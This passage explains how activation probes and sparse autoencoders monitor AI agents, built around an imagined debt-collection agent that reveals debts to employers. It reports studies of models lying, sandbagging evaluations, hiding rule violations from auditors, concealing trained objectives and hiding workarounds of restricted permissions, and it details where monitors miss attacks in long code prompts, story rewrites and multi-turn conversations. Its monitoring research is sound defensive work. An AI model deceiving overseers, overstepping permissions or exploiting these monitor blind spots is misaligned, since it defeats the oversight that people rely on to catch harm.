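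Most of the damaged probes needed no new labels. The repair runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model, estimates how the activations have shifted, and converts the new activations back into a form the old probe can use. It worked in all 111 cases that needed it. The study's standard for success was fairly low, since a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC, but the privacy probes typically recovered almost all of it. The method assumes that both versions have the same architecture, so it doesn't cover a switch to a different model.

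The firm has to rerun its labelled tests after every update to find out which probes need repair, so the test sets are worth maintaining even after the original training examples are no longer needed.

### Kinds of case that nobody wrote down

All these methods require someone to list the kinds of case first. For most of the results above, Checkervarty's prompts described the same kinds of conversation that the test sets contained, which a developer can't do without knowing what users will send.

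The study also tried general prompts, which gave the definition of the concept and one example but no list of kinds. With 590 examples each, the instruction probes reached an average AUROC of 0.71. Describing the six kinds raised it to 0.84 with the same number of examples. For one of the models that wrote the examples, adding more data from the general prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 at 80 examples to 0.71 at 590.

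Automated attackers recovered only part of the difference. Checkervarty had language models write conversations intended to fool the instruction probe, then added the successful ones to its training data. After ten rounds, the probe's AUROC had risen from 0.74 to 0.79 when the attackers knew only the definition, and to 0.87 when they also had the list of the kinds of mistake the tests would contain.

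The coverage problem therefore returns inside each concept. Suppose 80% of the agent's threats are of kinds that the firm listed, and the threat probe catches 95% of them. It also catches half of the remaining 20%, because the kinds have something in common. Its true recall is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

The probe will score 0.95 on the firm's own tests, because the firm built them from the same list of threat types as the training data. Of every 14 threats the probe misses, 10 are of a type absent from both.

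G gives a developer some idea of how bad this could be, because leaving out one kind of case at a time and measuring the loss simulates what happens when nobody thinks of that kind. The typical loss was 5% of the improvement for high-stakes situations. For instruction-following, it was a third on generated examples and about half on real ones. If the loss for a concept is large, the developer has reason to look for more kinds of case instead of generating more examples of the old ones.

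But the firm can only hold out kinds of examples that it has listed. It might collect letters to employers, voicemails and messages to relatives, and find that a probe trained on any two kinds detects the third. Then the agent schedules a "debt repayment call" in a calendar that the debtor shares with his colleagues. The probe could miss this, even though the firm was monitoring the concept and the probe had passed its tests, because nobody had written an example with a calendar.

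## Is it better to run many narrow monitors or a few broad ones?

A firm can add a monitor whenever it finds a gap, but every monitor also flags some harmless conversations, and someone has to read what it flags. A single broad monitor for anything that looks dangerous raises fewer false alarms than a hundred narrow ones, but it can miss harms that look ordinary.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose K monitors check every conversation, each with a false positive rate of a, and their mistakes are independent. The arithmetic is then the same as for one monitor that checks a task repeatedly:

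chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − a)^K

| Monitors | a = 1% | a = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |

If 100 monitors each flag 1% of harmless conversations, a service with 100,000 harmless conversations a day would flag about 63,000 of them. To keep the total to 5%, each monitor could flag only about 0.05%, and thresholds that strict lower recall. Setting a 0.05% threshold also takes more data, about 6,000 harmless cases by the same reasoning that gave 59 for a 5% threshold, though the firm can reuse the same cases for every monitor.

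Real monitors often make the same mistakes, which reduces the total share of harmless conversations flagged. Suppose the 100 monitors each had a 1% false alarm rate and formed ten groups of ten, with the members of each group always flagging the same conversations. The total would be 9.6%, the same as for ten independent monitors. But monitors that overlap this much probably catch the same failures too, so most of them add little. If no two monitors ever flagged the same harmless conversation, the total would be 100%. To find the true total, the firm can run all the monitors on one sample of harmless conversations and count the conversations that set off at least one alarm.

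Adding a second check that uses more compute also helps. Suppose an LLM judge rereads every flagged conversation and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The 63.4% then falls to 3.2%, and the 9.5% to about 0.5%. But in the first case the judge must read nearly two thirds of all traffic, which loses much of the compute saved by using probes. The judge will also clear some real failures. If the monitors catch 90% of failures and the judge confirms 90% of those, reviewers see 81%. The 95% may also be optimistic, because a harmless conversation that a probe flags is likely to resemble a real failure.

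### One probe for anything high-stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried the broad approach in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained a single probe to recognise situations where a model's output could have serious consequences, whatever the subject.

GPT-4o wrote the training data. It described pairs of situations in similar settings. In one pair, a class finds that a chemical plant is polluting the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. It then wrote messages that someone might send in each situation, varying the tone, length, style and language. The researchers discarded messages whose stakes were ambiguous and those that relied most on giveaway words such as "crisis" or "minimal", which left about 8,000 examples.

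They tested the probe on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes, social media posts and requests to agents with software tools. The mean AUROC was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on generated messages like those in training. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best LLM monitor caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. (GPT-4o also labelled the test data. Human annotators agreed with its labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.)

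The probe needs 16,384 arithmetic operations per token, while a judge with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. Even a hundred such probes would use about a ten-thousandth of the judge's computing power. So false alarms and the work of preparing data, rather than computing power, limit how many probes one can run.

In a post about the study, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues imagine running 50 or more probes for specific concepts on every interaction. If each probe had a 1% false positive rate and the errors were independent, 50 probes would together flag 39.5% of harmless conversations. In the paper, they warn that leaving an important concept off such a list could create blind spots.

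The researchers also suggest combining probes, since deception matters more when the stakes are high. If a firm sent conversations to reviewers only when both the deception and high-stakes probes raised an alarm, and each had an independent 1% false positive rate, only 0.01% of harmless conversations would reach reviewers. But reviewers would also not see any deception that the high-stakes probe missed. It would be safer to review every deception alarm, starting with those that have the highest high-stakes scores.

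### Harms that don't look high-stakes

The high-stakes probe can respond only to what the text reveals about a situation. When an agent at a financial firm looks up a stock price, the request seems routine, but a wrong answer could cost a trader a lot of money. McKenzie and colleagues found many misses of this kind in their data on agents.

Wording also affected the probe's score. Jokes sometimes lowered it on serious matters, as did a word such as "minor" before "wound". The probe failed on prompts advocating "responsible money laundering", and its score fell when a prompt asking for a Barcelona itinerary ended with a request for instructions on harassing people. But it flagged someone who had taken a food delivery out through an emergency exit.

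Deception doesn't always come with high stakes. The researchers compared GPT-4o's ratings of the stakes with how deceptively a Llama model behaved in several tests. In some tests, deception rose with the stakes, and in others there was no clear relationship. In a test where the model could hide a rule violation from an auditor, deception was more common when the stakes were lower. The researchers suggest this was because the model was more likely to admit a large violation. A filter that kept only high-stakes conversations would tend to discard those in which the model hid a small violation.

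The debt-collection agent's letter to an employer might well get past the probe, because it reads like office correspondence. Praise for a foolish business plan might too. Some harms are also small in each conversation but large in total. An agent that wrongly adds £2 to each debtor's balance overcharges debtors by £2 million over a million accounts.

### A narrow probe in varied traffic

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini detect a much narrower concept, requests for help with cyber-attacks. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that the simplest probe, which averages a score over all tokens, did much worse when the traffic differed from the training data. It missed 13.7% of short attacks, but 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code.

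A little arithmetic shows why averaging fails. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens, each with a score of 4, so that its average is 4. If 99,900 tokens of harmless code surround it, each with a score of −1, the average becomes

(100 × 4 − 99,900 × 1) / 100,000 = −0.995

which is almost the same as for harmless code alone.

A probe can instead use only the highest scores. One such design missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, probably because a few of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in a prompt will score high by chance. The redesigned probe that missed 3% of long attacks takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, and the researchers selected it. However, it missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that a Gemini model had rewritten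 as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a judge, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones.

Cyber misuse is hard to separate from legitimate work because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, which also resemble everyday programming questions. Someone who wants code to test whether a login form accepts malicious input may own the website or be trying to break into it. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

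Since attacks are rare, the researchers mostly wanted to avoid disturbing ordinary users. When they set the threshold, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on security questions. A false-alarm rate of 0.7% may be tolerable for one probe, but a hundred independent probes with that rate would together flag half of all harmless requests.

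Kramár and colleagues reduced errors further with a cascade, in which the probe classifies cases with very low or very high scores and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. The saving from using Flash on so few cases would shrink quickly with more concepts. If ten probes each sent an independent 8% of conversations to the language model, it would have to read 57% of the traffic. With a hundred probes, it would read nearly all of it.

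### Is deception one concept?

A deception monitor is broad only if different kinds of lie produce similar activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) found encouraging early evidence that they do. They trained a probe on simple factual statements, with an instruction to be honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests in which models hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation.

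Later tests were harder to pass. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained a probe on existing examples of lies and tested it on four other kinds of lie. The next table compares its AUROC on each kind with that of a probe trained on that kind.

| Lie | Trained on other lies | Trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Misleads the user about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
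| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives an answer it believes to be wrong in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

With an AUROC of 0.13, the probe gave the honest answer a higher score than the lie in 87% of pairs. Its recall was 99% on the first kind of lie and 0% on the last. A firm that tested it only on the first kind would think it had an excellent lie detector. The probes in the right-hand column show that the model's activations contained enough information to detect these lies, given the right training examples. The comparison isn't exact, because those probes read activations from after a follow-up question about deception.

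Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a clearer pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well between statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again on behalf of a supposed expert who preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a lie.

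*Rift* (2026) also reports transfer between subjects, with a probe trained on lies about geography working perfectly on lies about science and history. But all the lies came from the same role-play prompt and all the honest answers from short questions, so the probe may only have learned to recognise the prompt. Together, the studies suggest that changing the subject affects a deception probe less than changing why or how the model lies.

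A probe's name can hide this limit. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that some "deception" probes are trained on data that effectively teaches them to detect lies. The debt-collection agent could deceive a debtor without lying if it told him how to pay today but not that he can dispute the debt.

#### Separate probes or a joint one

One response is to build a probe for each kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 kinds, including bluffs, hoaxes and white lies, and compared the probes on ten datasets.

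| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| General deception probe | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates the advantage of the specialised probes, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its results on the test data. In a fairer experiment, they generated new examples of each kind of deception. Specialisation helped, but quite unevenly. The matching probe beat the general probe on 12 of the 16 kinds and was among the best three for 8, compared with about 3 if the 16 probes were ranked at random.

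The specialised probes also overlapped. Six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, gave scores that correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.97. Running all six would probably catch little more than running one or two.

Ying and colleagues instead trained one probe on every kind of lie together, and it performed well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. A joint probe has only one threshold and one false positive rate, which helps when false alarms are the main problem. But the researchers still had to collect examples of each kind of lie, so the joint probe takes about as much labelled data as several narrow ones.

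They also found a good way to predict how well a probe trained on one kind of lie would detect another. They compared the weights of the two probes, w_A and w_B, using a modified cosine similarity:

similarity = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) × √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Σ is the covariance of the test activations, a table of how much each one varies and how much each pair varies together. It gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, since the others barely affect a probe's score. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. A firm could use it to decide which monitors to merge. But the calculation requires a probe for each kind of lie, so it can't predict how well a monitor would do on a kind the firm has no examples of.

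### Detectors for any named concept

If the firm chooses many narrow monitors, it needs a quick way to train them. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method that can work with as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. A later version of the paper is titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*.

The method starts by recording the activations at the last token of each prompt, at every layer of the model. It trains a separate detector f on each layer. Unlike a linear probe, this detector can respond to combinations of activations. The method then calculates which changes in the activations would most affect the detector's output:

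M = (1/n) × Σ ∇f(x_i) ∇f(x_i)ᵀ

Here x_i is the row of activations for prompt i, n is the number of prompts, Σ sums over them, and ∇f(x_i) lists how quickly the output changes as each activation changes. The method uses M to give the influential directions more weight, retrains the detector, and repeats. Finally, it extracts the most influential directions from M at each layer, and another small model combines them into a single prediction.

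The researchers tested the method on seven benchmarks for hallucinations, toxicity, harmful content and falsehoods. On one hallucination test, detectors on Llama-3.1-8B were 93.8% accurate, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o as a judge. That comparison favours the detectors because they had trained on thousands of examples from the same benchmark. An ordinary logistic probe on the best single layer reached 92.8%, so most of the advantage over GPT-4o came from training on activations rather than from the more elaborate method. On another hallucination test, the method scored 68.4% and GPT-4o scored 66.9%.

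Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, trained probes for 11 concepts with 50 to 200 labelled prompts each. They mainly wanted to steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations. They report that these directions also worked reliably as monitors, while directions learned by fine-tuning did only slightly better than random ones. Many of the concepts, such as C++ code and positive sentiment, have little to do with safety, so the study is better evidence of how easily the method adapts than of how well it detects misconduct.

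Even if each detector is accurate, false positives add up when a firm runs many of them. If the errors behind the 93.8% accuracy were equally common among true and hallucinated answers, the false positive rate would be about 6%, and ten independent detectors with that rate would flag nearly half of all harmless conversations. Stricter thresholds would reduce the false positives, but the firm would need to measure how much recall it lost.

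### Choosing monitors under a budget

Suppose the firm's reviewers can handle false alarms on 1% of harmless conversations. One broad monitor can use the whole 1%, while ten independent narrow monitors get about 0.1% each. If the broad monitor covers 90% of failures and catches 43% of those, which was the high-stakes probe's recall at a 1% false-alarm rate, it catches 0.90 × 0.43, or 39%, of all failures. Narrow monitors that together cover only 60% of failures would need an average recall above 65% at their stricter threshold to do better. The 90% and 60% are invented. The firm can measure its own monitors' recall at both thresholds before choosing.

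A team must also consider which failures each monitor catches. For example, it might have a list of nine known failures and three candidate monitors, but be able to run only two of them.

| Monitors | Failures caught | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 6 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| B and C | 1 to 5, 7 to 9 | 8 |
| A and C | 1 to 9 | 9 |

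Monitors A and B catch the most failures individually, but they mostly catch the same ones. The best pair is A and C, even though C is the weakest monitor on its own.

With three candidates, the firm can check every pair. With 100 candidates and room for 20, there are too many combinations to check, so it can instead use a greedy rule, adding at each step the monitor that catches the most failures not yet caught. If the firm starts with A, it adds C next and finds the best pair. But A and B are tied at the start, and if the firm starts with B, it adds C and catches only eight failures.

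The greedy rule can't do much worse than that. Let the best possible choice of k monitors catch N failures. Whatever the greedy rule has caught so far, those k monitors together could make up the whole shortfall from N, so at least one of them could make up 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, which means that each step leaves no more than (1 − 1/k) of the previous shortfall. After k steps,

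failures caught ≥ N × (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) ≥ N × (1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.63 × N

For two monitors, the guarantee is 75% of the best total, and eight out of nine, or 89%, is above that. The same guarantee holds if the firm gives serious failures more weight.

It doesn't hold if the monitors have different costs and the firm picks the most failures caught per pound. With a budget of £100, a firm following that rule would buy a £1 monitor that catches one failure, and then couldn't afford a £100 monitor that catches 50. To guard against this, the firm can compare the rule's final selection with the best single monitor it can afford. False alarms can count as a cost too, but the firm should count only the harmless conversations that its other monitors don't already flag. McKenzie and colleagues also point to a framework by Hua and colleagues (2025), which combines monitors to maximise recall within a budget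 for monitoring and intervention.

These calculations apply only to failures that somebody has already listed. Suppose the firm could add a fourth monitor, D, which flags messages to third parties. D would catch the letter to the employer, but that failure isn't listed, and D catches none of the nine that are. The greedy rule therefore gives D a value of zero and never selects it, while A and C appear to catch everything.

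## Can a model's internal representations reveal concepts nobody listed?

The debt-collection firm could look inside the model for concepts missing from its list. An agent that writes to a debtor's employer presumably represents the employer, the debt and the disclosure somewhere in its activations, whether or not anyone monitors for them. Researchers can extract such concepts without naming them first, and have found a few that nobody expected. But no method yet finds every concept in a model, and the methods that find the most produce millions for people to sort through.

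### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Most of this work uses SAEs, the networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. An SAE has two parts. The encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present in a row of activations x:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

This is a linear probe without the sigmoid, and max(0, …) turns negative results into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations from the features alone. Each feature has a direction d_i, a row of numbers as long as x, and the decoder adds up the directions in proportion to the features' strengths:

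x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F·d_F

Here F is the number of features and c is a constant row. Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise a loss, averaged over a great many tokens:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + … + f_F|d_F|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Neither term requires labeled text.

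Suppose a model has only two activations, and an SAE has a feature for debts with the direction (1, 0) and a feature for employers with the direction (0, 1). A letter telling an employer about a debt produces the activations (3, 4). The two features can rebuild these exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If such letters are common enough, training will tend to produce a feature for telling employers about debts, even if nobody listed that concept.

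Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including in Japanese and Russian, and to photographs of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to scam emails, sycophantic praise, secrecy and biological weapons.

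### How the features get their names

Training produces numbered features, and the one for the Golden Gate Bridge is number 31,164,353. To name a feature, researchers usually give a language model some texts that strongly activate the feature and some that don't, and ask what the first group has in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a way to check the answer. A language model marks which texts in another set contain the proposed concept, and the researchers compare its marks with the feature's activity on those texts.

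Templeton and colleagues had another Claude model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features with simple meanings. Whenever one of these features was strongly active, the text matched its name. The researchers had more trouble measuring recall, which is how reliably a feature becomes active when its concept is present. A monitor that relies on a well-named feature may therefore still miss cases of the concept.

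People can also find a plausible name for a feature that means nothing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how models store features, describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021). Annotators read sets of sentences that scored highest along some direction in a language model's activations. They found a common pattern in 80% of the sets when the direction was one of the model's own coordinates and in 82% when it was random, compared with 14% when the sentences themselves were picked at random. Sentences that lie close together in the activations tend to resemble each other, so people can find a theme along almost any direction.

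Other patterns are hard to name. *TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a relative of the SAE that assigns each token to one of 800 learned patterns. Gemini, Google's language model, then proposed three names for each pattern, each based on a separate sample of text. At least two of the three names agreed for 422 of the 796 patterns that were common enough to test (53%). Those 422 patterns accounted for 46% of the tokens in the test data, so someone reading the record of a response would, on average, find no agreed name for more than half of its tokens.

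### Unknown to whom?

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at detecting known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher can't say in advance which concept will answer the question, though the concept itself may be ordinary. Everybody knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks. The disclosure of a debt is unknown in the same sense, since everyone at the firm would understand it as soon as somebody mentioned it.

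#### Detecting named concepts

SAEs have mostly done worse than other methods at detecting named concepts. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting 500 concepts in two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. According to Shi and colleagues, five methods trained on small sets of labelled examples outperformed SAE features. The best of them included linear probes and an even simpler method that takes the average activations when the concept is present and subtracts the average when it is absent. The comparison was slightly unfair to the SAE for the smaller model, which came from a version of the model that hadn't been through instruction training.

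Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) ran 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They expected SAEs to help most when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced or wrong, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. Classifiers that used SAE features beat ordinary probes on some datasets but did worse on average in each of these conditions. After these results, a research team at Google DeepMind announced it would give SAEs lower priority.

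Peng and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activations, so a classifier that uses only the features has less information than one that uses the activations. Someone who already has a concept in mind and can collect examples of it should therefore usually train a probe.

#### Discovering others

The best evidence that internal representations can reveal unlisted concepts comes from outside safety. Movva and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and had a language model name them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or counting phrases, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful. The same group applied SAEs to people's choices between pairs of chatbot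 answers, and found that people often chose toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. This is useful for a developer to know before training a model on those choices.

Templeton and colleagues recall a dispute about a small network trained on the board game Othello. The network represented whether the piece on each square belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. People had assumed it would represent the piece as black or white, so anyone training probes from a list would have listed those colors.

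Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have forgotten. Just before that answer, a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When the researchers raised this feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget things. They write that they might not have predicted this feature's involvement. Garg and colleagues mention a more demanding test by Marks and colleagues (2025), an audit in which learned features helped uncover an objective that a model had been trained to conceal.

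Missed cases also matter less in discovery than in monitoring. If a feature leads a researcher to suspect that surprising headlines attract readers, the researcher can label headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis. The feature may miss some surprising headlines, but the researcher no longer needs it once the headlines are labelled. A monitor that relies on the feature has no labels to catch what the feature misses. Developers could therefore use an SAE to find a concept, then collect examples and train a probe for it.

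Shi and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the comparisons on named concepts leave the benefit of finding previously unspecified ones "unmeasured". The safety features in Claude 3 Sonnet are selected examples of what an SAE can suggest, and nobody has shown how well they would perform as monitors. Movva and colleagues did measure discovery, but they had a number to predict for every headline. The debt-collection firm could do the same by looking for features that are more active in letters that led to complaints. It would find many reasons why debtors complain. But the debtor who never learns about the letter to his employer doesn't complain, so the feature for that letter would not predict complaints.

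A fairer test for monitoring would be to plant several kinds of misconduct in a model, give the model to several teams but an SAE to only some of them, and count how many kinds each team finds.

### Would a bigger dictionary find everything?

When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet, it could name all the London boroughs and many streets within them. But they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest sparse autoencoder, so the autoencoder lacked features for some concepts the model had learned.

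To find out which concepts get a feature, the researchers looked for features representing 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones didn't. A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use. That number excludes the many features that had died during training, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The last column below applies this frequency rule.

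| Features in dictionary | Dead | In use | Even chance of a feature if a concept occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of features in use grew only about 11-fold. The researchers estimate that an SAE would need about a billion features in use to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. With 65% of features dead, it would need almost three billion in total. The training data would probably have to grow in proportion, since a concept must appear a certain number of times for the SAE to learn it.

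The loss function helps explain the pattern. In the earlier example, a feature for telling employers about debts lowers the loss by 2λ each time the combination occurs. If the combination occurs once in a billion tokens, the average reduction is two billionths of λ per token, and training can lower the loss more by using that feature for something more common.

An SAE can also miss a concept that is only weakly present. Suppose a concept contributes a strength s along a direction of length 1, and only one feature, with activation f, can represent it. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. This is lowest when f = s − λ/2, or when f = 0 if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, the SAE records a concept of strength 5 as 4.5 and one of strength 0.4 as zero. Even an SAE with a feature for concealment might therefore record nothing when the model is only slightly inclined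 to conceal something.

Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the middle layer alone. Finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did. They also say they don't know how anyone could tell that a list of features was complete.

#### Rare and dangerous

Whether an SAE has a feature for a concept depends on how often the concept occurs in its training text, which can be very different from how often a model misbehaves. Deception, blackmail and poisonings are common in novels and newspapers, so it isn't surprising that the SAEs had features for deception and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues also found that features often respond both to general discussion of a concept and to specific instances. For example, a feature for security vulnerabilities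 was active on essays about them and on faulty code. They hope that an SAE trained on enough general discussion of a danger will also detect it in practice, but they call the evidence very preliminary.

This gives little reassurance about dangers that people have hardly written about. Few texts, for example, describe an AI agent that reveals a man's debt to his colleagues by putting a repayment call in a shared calendar. The researchers' training data contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude, so behaviour peculiar to AI assistants was probably even rarer there than in practice. A developer could improve on this by training the SAE on the agent's own transcripts, without knowing which failures they contain. But a failure that occurs in one letter in a million would still be rare in that data.

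An SAE may still capture a concept that has no dedicated feature through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" would together identify New York City. The calendar entry might similarly activate features for debts, colleagues and shared documents. But someone would have to think of that combination, just as someone has to write each of GAVEL's rules.

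#### More features, or more concepts?

SAEs split one feature into several as they grow, so a larger dictionary doesn't contain proportionally more concepts. The smallest of the three SAEs had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the largest had eleven. Some larger SAEs also had new features, such as a group about earthquakes that the smallest lacked. But splitting can also happen when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, in which a dictionary of 1,000 random features had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

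Splitting can also weaken a feature that people rely on. In the example with two activations, the letter to the employer activates only the new combined feature, because activating the debt feature as well would raise the penalty. A firm monitoring the debt feature would find that it no longer activates on the letters that cause the problem.

Researchers call this absorption, and it happens in real models. Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that responded to words beginning with S but not to the word "short". A separate feature for "short" indicated the first letter instead. Across many SAEs, the average rate of absorption in this spelling task was as high as 35%, and it rose as dictionaries got larger and sparser. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurement depends on thresholds set by hand and that nobody has tested much beyond spelling. Still, looking at the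 examples that activate a feature most strongly won't reveal the problem, because they include only cases in which the feature was active.

SAEs trained on the same data with the same dictionary size don't always learn the same features. In one comparison of two SAEs that differed only in their random starting points, 94% of the features in the first had a close match in the second. Later work suggests that the features that vary between SAEs mostly respond to rare details of wording and have little effect on the model. They may still be worth examining for someone looking for rare concepts, and training several SAEs would be one way to collect more of them.

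### Someone still has to choose

At five seconds each, reading just the names of twelve million features would take one person more than eight years of full-time work, so Templeton and colleagues searched for the ones they wanted. They gave the model a text about a concept and looked at which features were most active, or used several texts and kept the features active on all of them. To exclude irrelevant features, they added contrasting texts. Sometimes they had Claude write the examples, such as stories about AIs pretending to be good.

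The researchers found most of the safety features because they were already looking for deception, sycophancy or dangerous content. Adding each one took less work with the SAE, because a prompt or two replaced a labelled training set. The firm would still need a test set to measure how many cases each feature catches.

They also tried a more open search, in which they chose only the subject. They asked the model questions about itself, such as how it was feeling, and removed the features that were also active when they asked about the weather. The remaining features included ones for ghosts, for being trapped, for AI becoming self-aware and threatening humanity, and for people who say "I'm fine" without meaning it. The researchers warn against reading much into the results, because a model could use a feature for dangerous AI simply to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

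The firm could adapt this method by comparing the features active in the agent's letters with those active in letters by its best human staff, without having to name a failure first. Someone would have to read the list of differences, but recognising a problem on a list is much easier than thinking of it unprompted.

An experiment called SHIFT, also by Marks and colleagues, suggests that a short list of features can be useful. They trained a classifier to tell two professions apart, using data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer, and identified 67 features that influenced the classifier. A person reviewed these and switched off the 55 that were unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the group where the classifier did worst rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 features at random made no difference. Shi and colleagues point out that the person knew the task and what an irrelevant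 feature would look like. The method therefore replaced labelled data but still depended on human judgement.

TRACE selects patterns without a person reading them. For each of the 800 patterns, it compares the share of responses labelled harmful among those where the pattern appears with the share overall. If 20% of all responses are harmful, a pattern that appears in 40 responses, 30 of them harmful, gets

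(30 + 10 × 0.20) / (40 + 10) = 0.64

The extra tens keep the estimate close to the overall rate when a pattern is rare. Since 0.64 is well above 0.20, the system treats the pattern as harmful and can alter the model's activations whenever it appears, even if nobody has named it. This improves on monitors that need a named concept. But people, or classifiers trained by people, supplied the labels, so if they labelled letters to employers as safe, the system would treat the corresponding pattern as benign.

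#### Monitoring a model during training

In April 2026, Anthropic offered its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anthropic separately reports its monitoring of the model's behaviour during training.

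The card also analyses activations during overly aggressive actions, including the role of features for "transgressive action". It examines cases in which the model hid that it had worked around restricted permissions or had access to the correct answer to a task. It also looks for signs that the model recognised a test, or the presence of a grader, without mentioning it. A safety researcher could have named all of these behaviours beforehand. By the time the card was published, people had sorted the findings into familiar concepts, whatever first drew their attention to a particular transcript.

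Some selection is unavoidable because too many features are active to review them all. If 300 features are active on each token, a 10,000-token transcript has three million feature activations, and every transcript will include some that sound alarming. A monitor can watch a chosen set of features or flag whatever is statistically unusual. Flagging unusual activations doesn't require a list, but most of them will come from unusual topics, and someone must still decide which ones indicate misconduct.

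### Having a model describe the activations

Some newer methods turn activations into ordinary sentences instead of using the dictionary. Barez and colleagues cover two of them. Patchscopes inserts activations from one text into a separate prompt and has the language model itself explain them. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to put activations into words, so a person can ask questions about them. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, also produce open-ended text.

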